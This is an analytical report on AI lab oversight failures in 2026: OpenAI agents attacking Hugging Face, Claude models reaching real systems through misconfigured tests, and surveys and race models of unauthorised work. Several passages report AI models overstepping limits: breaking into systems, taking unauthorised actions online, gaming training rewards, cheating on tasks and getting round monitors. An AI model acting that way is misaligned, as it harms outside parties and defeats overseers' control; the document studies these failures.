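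METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models were involved, what instructions they received and how they behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs as out of scope. None of the seven questions covered who had approved the test conditions or why the tests had resumed on 7 July. OpenAI asked to add one question, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

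OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read came from the last week of that period. They could not study the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems. According to a New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought this break-in was probably more important for judging how serious the problem was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. METR could publish the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public.

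The limits caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, argued that METR would not get enough access. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that safety assessors have access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have trade secrets.

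OpenAI replied that it had set an important precedent for the industry, and METR largely agreed. The company shared more than a thousand unedited records, and its staff answered questions during a busy period. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it. But METR admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting decisions. According to The Decoder, METR had estimated that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

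The most detailed outside account of the incident therefore contains almost nothing about managers' decisions. METR had only what OpenAI agreed to share. In the insulin case, the decisive evidence came from notebooks and letters uncovered by a lawsuit, so California's lawsuit may be the better source on who approved what.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into real computer systems in three incidents. An outside firm's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and Anthropic had deliberately provided the models without their usual safeguards against hacking.

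The earliest incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The office objects that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company would ever have found the incidents on its own.

Anthropic concedes much of this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), admitting that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had reviewed only a sample of most test records, and only after the tests. The models' instructions also wrongly said that they had no internet access. This is a clearer case of negligence than OpenAI's. There is no sign that anyone rushed the tests or ran them without permission, and checking the connection beforehand would have exposed the mistake.

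In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. But the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, and the next incident happened in that area.

In another test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Checking the connection would not have prevented this, because the evaluators had chosen to accept the risk of giving the model access.

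Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was also producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the July incidents, because a model that earns rewards by cheating in training may cheat elsewhere.

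After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside testers' hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own hacking tests. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, though some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand. Outside testers must now confirm that the test environment is sealed before every evaluation. Anthropic also asks them to check that each task can be solved, because models often look for other ways to complete an impossible one. The same check would have been useful to OpenAI, whose models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

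A more careful approval process might not have prevented the incidents at Anthropic, though. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release model audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A manager who read those audits carefully could still have approved the tests.

### Why internal use gets less review

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters at a briefing on 29 September that models inside AI companies often had not gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He called the missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not point to a specific case. Chan and his colleague Sam Manning, who joined him at the briefing, had just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder on AI that speeds up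 its own development.

A release is easy to notice because it has a date, an announcement and customers. Someone can also refuse to approve it. Internal use may begin when a researcher opens a program, and there is no set point at which the company must ask whether the model is safe enough.

Companies also have good reasons to trust their own employees more than the public. Many safeguards exist to stop malicious customers, and an engineer testing defences needs to do things a customer should not. OpenAI noted that only a small number of its staff used the prototype. But the number of users is a poor guide to the risk if each can start thousands of agents. According to METR, the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents across several models.

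Outsiders are also less likely to catch a mistake during internal testing. Grok's users noticed its odd answers and changed instructions, and xAI had to explain them, but nobody outside OpenAI could see its internal tests until they affected another company. According to Mother Jones, Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had got round monitors or other limits during testing. Most were not public, and none was known to have caused tangible harm. The total can't be compared with California's count of 80, because the two may be based on quite different definitions of an incident.

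A company's most capable model may never come up for a release decision. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and had no plans to release it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic did not hide the model, which it discussed in a public risk report.

The same risk report revealed that Anthropic did not run its bioweapon filters on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap affected 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had not noticed it earlier, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Contractors are neither the public nor ordinary employees, so each team might have assumed that another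 had covered them, but missing the gap for eleven months was still negligent.

The evidence is weaker for everyday internal use than for tests. OpenAI was monitoring most of its employees' use of coding agents before July, and Anthropic also monitored its internal coding agents. The gaps that led to the known attacks were in evaluations and training, where staff had deliberately removed safeguards. Chan's description fits evaluations and training better than it fits an engineer using a model to write code, although companies publish too little about internal use for outsiders to be sure.

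### Training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has also taken precautions that it said significantly delayed its research. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

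In September one of OpenAI's models got through the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review of past records found other cases nobody had detected, and OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because its researchers had raised security concerns.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than the training pauses that an internal objection can prevail. OpenAI stopped the prototype only after it had attacked another company, when continuing would have been very hard to defend. Researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had access to it, and management gave up the release. A year and a half earlier, OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o although some of its testers felt uneasy. The researchers' concerns in 2026 were far more serious than the GPT-4o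 testers' had been, and the company was under intense public scrutiny, so it is uncertain whether the researchers would have prevailed under less scrutiny.

Anthropic stopped work twice earlier in the year, months before the July incidents became public and drew scrutiny. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after staff saw the model learning to game its rewards, and in April it froze its training environments. The evidence for this comes only from Anthropic. Fixing a model that cheats also makes a better product, so the company may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to act.

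### Three dismissals

In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff called in three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. A week later the company fired them. It suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Mint. Balesni said the investigators had named Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on METR's investigation. Earlier that month, the news site The Information had reported on a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made the model's reasoning harder to follow.

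OpenAI said the three had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that OpenAI had not approved for this purpose. The company said these messages were not the only reason for the firings.

The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues about new model designs that would make it harder to follow a model's reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Korbak was on the team OpenAI had assigned to work with METR. He called disappearing messages a basic security practice. Greenblatt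 denies leaking to The Information.

Wang said OpenAI told her it had fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its complaint against her unclear.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three published a letter about the allegations, and that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. No independent body has tested either account. An employer can reasonably object if staff discuss secret designs in messages that delete themselves. But if OpenAI had authorised the contact with Greenblatt, as Balesni says, the dispute is about what he shared and how, and a researcher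 could have broken the terms unintentionally.

Korbak says that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the effect would be plausible even if OpenAI had been right about the leak, because people tend to say less when they are unsure what they are allowed to say. He wants companies to write clear rules for how staff can deal with auditors.

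## Surveys of researchers and safety staff

Korbak's claim that his former colleagues are afraid to raise concerns would be easier to judge if someone had asked all of them anonymously. Scientists have answered anonymous questions about breaking rules far more often than AI company staff have.

### Admissions about human-subject rules

*Scientists behaving badly* (Martinson, Anderson and de Vries, 2005) describes a 2002 survey of early- and mid-career American scientists who held NIH grants. The scientists reported what they had done in the previous three years. About 52% of the mid-career scientists and 43% of the early-career scientists who received the questionnaire completed it, giving 3,247 anonymous replies.

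The Health Care Renewal blog post *"Scientists Behaving Badly" and "Unreasonable Managerial Demands"* (2005) reported that only 0.3% of those surveyed, about ten scientists, admitted ignoring major aspects of the requirements for research on people. Bioethics Today's *Scientists Behaving Badly* reported that nearly 8% admitted getting round aspects they judged to be minor.

The respondents decided for themselves which breaches were minor. A scientist who added a blood test to an approved study without going back to the IRB might well have called that minor. Other minor breaches, such as filing a consent form late, would not make the work unauthorised. The true share who did unauthorised work could therefore be well above 0.3%, but the survey can't show how far above. Many of the scientists presumably worked with cells or mice and never needed IRB approval, so the rates among those who did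 need it were probably higher.

A larger group, 15.5%, had changed the design, methods or results of a study under pressure from a funder. This was the most common of the ten behaviours the researchers treated as most serious. A letter in ASM News' *Scientists Behaving Badly* objected that changing a study's design is very different from changing its results. A scientist could truthfully have answered yes whether the funder had insisted on a larger control group, which would improve the study, or wanted a side effect left out, which would corrupt it.

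About 21% of mid-career scientists reported changing a study under pressure from a funder, against fewer than 10% of early-career scientists. The mid-career scientists may be more willing to give in to pressure, but they also deal with funders more often. If a study involved people, a new design would normally have needed approval from an institutional review board (IRB), but the survey question did not cover whether the scientists had sought it.

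### Pressure, fairness and the chance of being caught

In a further analysis published in 2006, Martinson's team found that scientists who felt unfairly treated, either in the rewards they received or in how their institution made decisions, reported more misbehaviour. Researchers have found the same pattern in other workplaces. According to *Dark Tetrad and workplace deviance*, a meta-analysis found that misbehaviour at work had an average correlation of −0.22 with fair procedures and −0.28 with fair rewards. These correlations are modest, and the larger one means that differences in the perceived fairness of rewards account for about 8% of the variation in misbehaviour.

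If unfairness encourages people to break rules, a slow or arbitrary review committee could provoke some of the evasion it exists to prevent. But the link could also run the other way, because someone whose committee has just refused their proposal or caught them breaking a rule is likely to think the procedure unfair.

The largest study of pressure is *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (2022). Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues invited researchers at all 22 Dutch universities and university medical centres, and 6,813 completed the survey. The response rate was 21% at the eight institutions where they could calculate it.

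The survey covered eleven questionable practices, such as leaving a study's flaws out of the paper or keeping poor notes. Respondents rated how often they did each from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and 51% gave at least one practice a score of 5 or more, which the survey team counted as frequent. Starting work without approval was not one of the eleven, so the results apply to unauthorised work only by analogy.

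Researchers who felt more pressure to publish were more likely to engage in these practices. The odds of frequently engaging in at least one rose by 22% for each standard deviation of extra pressure, which would take a typical respondent from a 51% chance to about 56%. Pressure to win funding made no measurable difference, and neither did competition in the field after adjusting for the other factors.

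The researchers found no clear link, however, between publication pressure and fabrication (inventing data) or falsification (manipulating data), although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one. Respondents who thought reviewers were likely to detect bad practice were less likely to have done either, and the odds fell by more than a third for each standard deviation increase in the perceived chance of detection. This is some evidence that the chance of being caught matters more than pressure when the breach is serious. But people who have cheated successfully may have learned that reviewers miss a lot, which would produce the same result.

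Publication pressure also does little to explain the differences between career stages. Postdoctoral researchers and assistant professors felt the most pressure, but PhD candidates and junior researchers had slightly higher odds of engaging in questionable practices. Gopalakrishna and colleagues suggest that poor supervision and inexperience may cause young researchers to engage in some of these practices unintentionally. Ullrich's first mistake with the insulin gene would fit that explanation.

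Pressure may make people cut corners, but such results do not prove it. People who have cut corners have a reason to remember the pressure as intense, because it is a better excuse than laziness. Bad management might also cause both unrealistic deadlines and careless work in a laboratory. The Dutch researchers adjusted for field, rank and gender, but no survey taken at a single time can adjust for every difference between laboratories.

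### Why people under-report

Few people have a reason to report their own or their employer's rule-breaking in a questionnaire, and anonymity helps only if they trust it. Those with the most to hide may also be the least likely to reply. In the Dutch survey, nearly four in five of the people invited at the eight institutions did not complete the questionnaire.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues tried to reduce the fear of confessing by using a technique called randomised response for the questions on fabrication and falsification. In a simple version, each person secretly rolls a die before answering. Anyone who rolls a one must answer yes, anyone who rolls a six must answer no, and the rest tell the truth. A yes no longer incriminates anybody, because it may have come from the die. Researchers can still work out the overall rate, since they know how many forced answers to expect:

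share answering yes = 1/6 + (2/3 × true rate)

If 4% of the respondents had falsified data, about 19% would answer yes. The forced answers add noise, which in this version makes the margin of error about three times as large as with a direct question.

With randomised response, 4.2% of the Dutch researchers admitted falsification, compared with 0.3% of the American scientists asked directly about falsifying or "cooking" data. The surveys differed in country, period and wording, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the method. But its size is a good reason to treat the 0.3% who admitted ignoring major human-subject rules as a minimum. The Dutch team did not use randomised response for the eleven lesser practices because it would have made the survey too long.

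Surveys can't reveal breaches that people don't know they have committed, even if respondents are promised secrecy. Before the laboratory meeting in February 1977, Ullrich would have answered honestly that he had followed the rules.

The number of researchers who have ever broken a rule is also different from the number of times rules are broken. Earlier work often confused the two, according to Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries for *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*. They found that many researchers had been involved in questionable practices but few used them systematically. Even if a third of scientists have skipped an approval once, most studies could still have been properly approved.

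### When working without permission pays

In 1968 an employee of the American company 3M produced a glue that did not stick properly. The company dropped the project, but he kept working on it unofficially. Six years later, with a colleague's help, he found a use for the glue in the Post-it note, according to an article by Criscuolo and ter Wal of Imperial College London. Such unofficial research is called bootlegging. *Bootlegging in high technology R&D departments*, a thesis from Cranfield University, notes that a large majority of researchers who wrote about the practice viewed it positively, mostly on the basis of one or a few case studies.

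*Stealing Fire*, a 2010 paper by Charalampos Mainemelis, proposes an explanation for one form of unauthorised research, in which an employee keeps working on a new idea after a manager has ordered them to stop. He calls this creative deviance. He argues that companies urge everybody to be creative but cannot fund every idea, so some employees accept the goal of being creative but disobey the order to stop. In his account, the number who disobey also depends on how firmly managers enforce such orders.

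The theory treats the rule-breaker as a loyal employee with too few resources, which is sometimes too kind. *The nature of underground innovation* (de Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann, 2025) distinguishes missionary, user and exploratory orientations. The last two suggest that some people are meeting their own needs or following their curiosity, which the theory does not explain well.

In *Going underground*, the best-known attempt to measure the benefits of bootlegging, Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal (2014) asked research and development staff how far they agreed with a few statements, such as that they took time for unofficial projects that might later become official. They compared the answers with each person's innovative performance and found that employees who reported more bootlegging tended to perform better. Since a company may give its successful inventors more freedom, they also tried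 to check that better performance was not the cause of the bootlegging.

Bootlegging was associated with better results in units that were already innovative and where colleagues also bootlegged. But employees who increased their bootlegging while the company was making its research procedures more formal were less likely to innovate. The rewards of working without permission therefore seem to depend on how much the people nearby tolerate it. They also depend on who does it. *Bootlegging and Individual Innovation Performance* (Huang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that bootlegging helps on the whole and that people with high status and high creativity benefit.

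This is the best evidence that unauthorised work can benefit the inventor and the employer, but it does not measure harm to anyone else. By this measure, Levandowski's drives on routes Google had forbidden might have counted as a success, because they produced data he considered invaluable, and Taylor's injured back would not have been counted. The statements also do not separate projects that needed a safety review from those that only lacked a budget, such as a secret test of a weak glue, which risks wasting some of the company's time.

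The proposed explanation for why bootlegging works also applies poorly to dangerous research. Criscuolo and colleagues argue that it lets people explore unfamiliar ground and delay the assessment of an idea until it is strong enough to survive. That makes sense when the risk is that an impatient manager will reject a promising idea. Safety review deals with risks to patients or the public, who may already have been harmed by the time the idea is mature. Cline's two patients would have been no safer if the IRB had waited for better results before judging his experiment.

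### The people who certified Boeing's aircraft

Boeing asked its own reviewers about pressure two years before the first of two 737 MAX crashes that together killed 346 people. These reviewers are Boeing employees whom the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows to approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but in this role they are supposed to represent the FAA. They therefore resemble an AI company's safety staff more than a university's IRB does.

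More than 520 of these employees took the survey in November 2016. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on its 737 MAX investigation, published in 2020, states that 39% of respondents believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of that group, 80% said they had experienced it more than once, or about 31% of all respondents. They mentioned workload, the schedule and the confusion of having two roles.

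DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee, told colleagues that 29% were also worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, instead cited the 97% who understood how to report it when he testified in 2019. The two figures are compatible, because a person can know how to report pressure and still expect to suffer for it. More than 80% were confident that procedures existed to deal with their concerns, according to *From WSJ*, a newspaper report copied to a pilots' forum, so the results were less bleak than the 39% alone suggests.

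The survey took place before the crashes, so hindsight cannot have affected the answers. "Undue" is a matter of judgement, though, and some respondents may have used it to describe ordinary impatience. The figures also do not show how many people approved something they would otherwise have rejected, because somebody who resisted every demand would still have counted among the 39%.

The survey is only loosely linked to the 737 MAX because it covered employees working on a range of airliners, as BloombergQuint reported. Boeing did have commercial reasons to hurry and to avoid awkward findings on the MAX. In 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not switch freely between the old model and the new one. The committee concluded that costs and schedules had influenced the design. But nobody has matched the survey answers to particular approvals.

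The FAA later sent Boeing two letters of investigation about potential undue pressure on these employees, in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020). In February 2024, more than seven years after Boeing's own staff had described the problem, an expert panel that Congress had ordered reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere. The panel thought retaliation was still possible through decisions on pay and layoffs.

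A confidential survey also helps only if someone acts on the results or lets others see them. Boeing did not include this survey in the documents it formally gave the House committee, which got it from a whistleblower instead.

### What AI company staff have said

No comparable figure has been published for the reviewers at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and most of the evidence comes from interviews. In March 2024, before the incidents of 2026, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a US government-commissioned report whose co-author found the level of concern among staff "difficult to overstate".

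Employees have since become more outspoken. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, reporters spoke to a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Six said some staff were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Some staff had also formed a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. In November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. These sources thought AI's power was quickly outgrowing people's ability to control it.

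Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to go public within a year, so employees who owned stock had a financial reason to keep such worries to themselves. This makes it more likely that those who gave interviews were sincerely alarmed. But the interviews can't show how widespread the alarm is, because reporters look for people with something to say, and contented employees rarely call them. Two dozen sources could be most of a safety team or a small minority of the company.

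The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" has the same limitation on a larger scale. It was published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, and called on the government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). By September more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed, Fortune (2026) reported in its article on Coxon's resignation.

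The 1,300 signatories volunteered, and nobody recorded how many colleagues saw the letter and declined. Some may have disagreed, while others may have agreed but feared for their careers. At Anthropic, the chief executive's signature made it safer to sign and perhaps a little awkward to refuse. The letter is good evidence that many senior people wanted a way to slow development. It is not evidence about whether any of them had seen a colleague run a test without permission, because someone can support slower development at a company that follows all its own rules.

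Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported a study in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. This widely repeated figure is hard to compare with the 29% at Boeing. "AI worker" could mean anyone from a safety researcher at Anthropic to a salesperson at a company that has bought a chatbot. Keeping quiet in a meeting is also a lower bar than fearing the consequences of a formal report, since people hold back in meetings for many reasons.

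A more suitable survey comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees. AIWI designed the questionnaire with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The questions cover the concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they can use. AIWI plans to publish a report on the answers.

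In such a small field, it is hard to protect the survey's respondents and still trust the data. Respondents need not name their employer, since a safety researcher at a small company might be easy to identify. AIWI must therefore keep out impostors in other ways, such as by asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer. It promises to collect no metadata but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This might worry a cautious employee after seeing OpenAI's security staff ask three researchers to unlock their phones.

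AIWI has also compiled 22 whistleblower cases from seven AI and technology companies. Sixteen are anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026. The collection doesn't include people who had something to report but didn't report it.

A survey to measure how common unauthorised work is would have to ask staff what they have done as well as what worries them. It could easily adapt Martinson's question to ask whether, in the past three years, they have trained, tested or used a model without an approval their company required. Randomised response would give respondents some protection, but it needs thousands of replies for a precise estimate, and the safety teams are much smaller than that. Many employees might also be unable to answer, because the rules on testing and internal use are often too vague for them to know whether they needed approval.

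## Formal models of racing, acting alone and being caught

Formal models start from people's motives for skipping an approval. Surveys can count those who admit to it, but are a poor guide to why they did it. There are simple models of rivalry, honest misjudgement and weak punishment, and in each, work goes ahead that should have waited.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger μ is, the more the result depends on capability and the less it depends on skipping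 precautions.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and taking the win from a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. It keeps cutting until the gain equals the loss:

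s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.9, a team that drops to 0.89 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. This adds 0.009 to its expected payoff, while the added risk of disaster subtracts 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5, where the winner causes a disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both were completely safe. Neither team gains by returning to complete safety alone, because it would win only one race in eight against a rival at 0.5.

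With five teams, the same formula gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% risk of disaster. Each team now has a smaller chance of winning if it doesn't cut corners on safety, so it has less to lose by cutting them.

Knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
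|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% | 42% |

If both teams' capabilities are known, the leader has to consider whether the other team could overtake it by taking more risk. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has to lower its safety to 0.3 before the other team gives up, so it runs a 70% risk. A leader that is 1 or more ahead can choose complete safety. Teams that don't know the capabilities can't adjust their safety in response to a narrow lead.

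Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

The result depends heavily on enmity. A company's managers would presumably rather lose sales to a rival than cause a catastrophe, so e = 1 looks too high for the worst dangers. For lesser dangers it may be too low, because a company might mind a rival's success more than an accident that would mostly hurt strangers. The model excludes values of e above 1.

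The teams also choose their safety level only once, and precautions never help them win. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work at all. The objection is fair for faults customers would notice, such as a model that cheats on its tasks. It is weaker for a test of hacking skills, where better monitoring would have protected Hugging Face without making OpenAI's model more useful.

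### Races in which teams can respond

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, are less sure that racing should be regulated. In their model, teams work towards a large prize over a series of rounds and tend to copy whichever behaviour earns more. An unsafe team works v times as fast as a safe one, but with probability r it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

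If the prize dwarfs what teams earn along the way, two safe teams each expect half of it. Two unsafe teams expect the same share v times sooner, but keep it only with probability 1 − r. The safe pair therefore does better if (1 − r) × v is less than 1, or

r > 1 − 1/v

Safe behaviour may still fail to spread, because a safe team that meets an unsafe one gets nothing. Against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, safe teams earn more only if

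r > 1 − 1/(3v)

For v = 1.5, the two limits on the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Suppose the risk is 60%. If the prize is worth 1 and earnings are adjusted for speed, two safe teams earn 0.5 each and two unsafe teams earn 0.3 each. But an unsafe team earns 0.6 against a safe one, so either team in a safe pair would gain by becoming unsafe. Regulation would help in this case. Above 78%, teams behave safely without regulation, and below 33%, regulation would reduce their earnings.

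Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average earnings of the teams in the race. They also tried versions in which a setback hurts rival teams, and the limits for short races did not change. But their measure leaves out harm to those outside the race, such as hospital patients or hacked companies, who have no chance of the prize. A 30% risk of an accident that harmed them would fall in the range where regulation lowers welfare in the model, which is a reason to distrust that part of the result.

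*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they advance their capabilities at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, g, measured as a fraction of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

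The outcome depends on how the risk from racing compares with two limits, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing has a higher payoff than staying level and safe, and no lasting restraint is stable. Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off if both held back, but a firm that slows down against a rival that always races only loses its lead. Racing and restraint are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races.

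In this model, a greater danger makes firms more careful even without any law, but only if it threatens their profits. If a risk is small for shareholders, firms only race, even when the risk is large for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms took the losses to others into account.

They also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about knowing a rival's progress. At intermediate risk, they find that restraint lasts only if a firm can soon see that its rival is racing. If a firm sees its rival's models only once they are deployed, and working safely means advancing at half of full speed, a rival that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten this delay by reporting on unreleased models.

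The two models differ because Armstrong's teams can respond to what they learn about one another only by choosing how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that finds its rival racing can start racing too, and this threat deters both from racing. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic, since AI companies release models every few months and watch one another closely. But an executive who expects the next model to decide who wins may behave more like one of Armstrong's teams.

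The models agree more on the effect of the number of competitors. Han and colleagues find that with more teams, unsafe work spreads against the teams' own interests under a wider range of conditions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and others in which dividing the same resources among more firms shifts the firms towards speed.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot speed up safety research. This is a serious limitation, because real companies can move people between safety research and other work, as Anthropic did in 2026. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another race model, lists the same limitation among its own, along with its assumption of two identical players.

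*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 338 people each played a company racing against one other company. A safe move took the company one step forward, and an unsafe move took it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The player further ahead at the end won a prize. A winner who had always played unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings, depending on the group. The chance was lower for winners who had sometimes played safe.

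For unsafe work at one and a half times the speed, the limit in Han's earlier model is 78%, so players should have been much more careful when the risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference. Their experiment differed from the model in that only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Still, the result counts against any model in which people weigh the risk accurately. The players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

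Players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. When the two were level and the player had just played safe, the odds were nearly twice as high as after a safe move by the opponent. The evidence that falling behind led to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one.

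AI companies' own records would provide a better test. If each company logged how long it tested every model and when it learned of a rival's plans, outsiders could see whether testing got shorter after that. GPT-4o's single week of testing before Google's conference fits the prediction, but nobody has published comparable figures for launches without a rival close behind.

### Acting alone

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to show that a group can do harm even if all its members mean well, because only one of them has to misjudge the risk.

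Their model has N people, each able to start a project alone. The project has a true value for everyone, which nobody knows. Each person estimates it with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If a single person wrongly approves a harmful project with probability p, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

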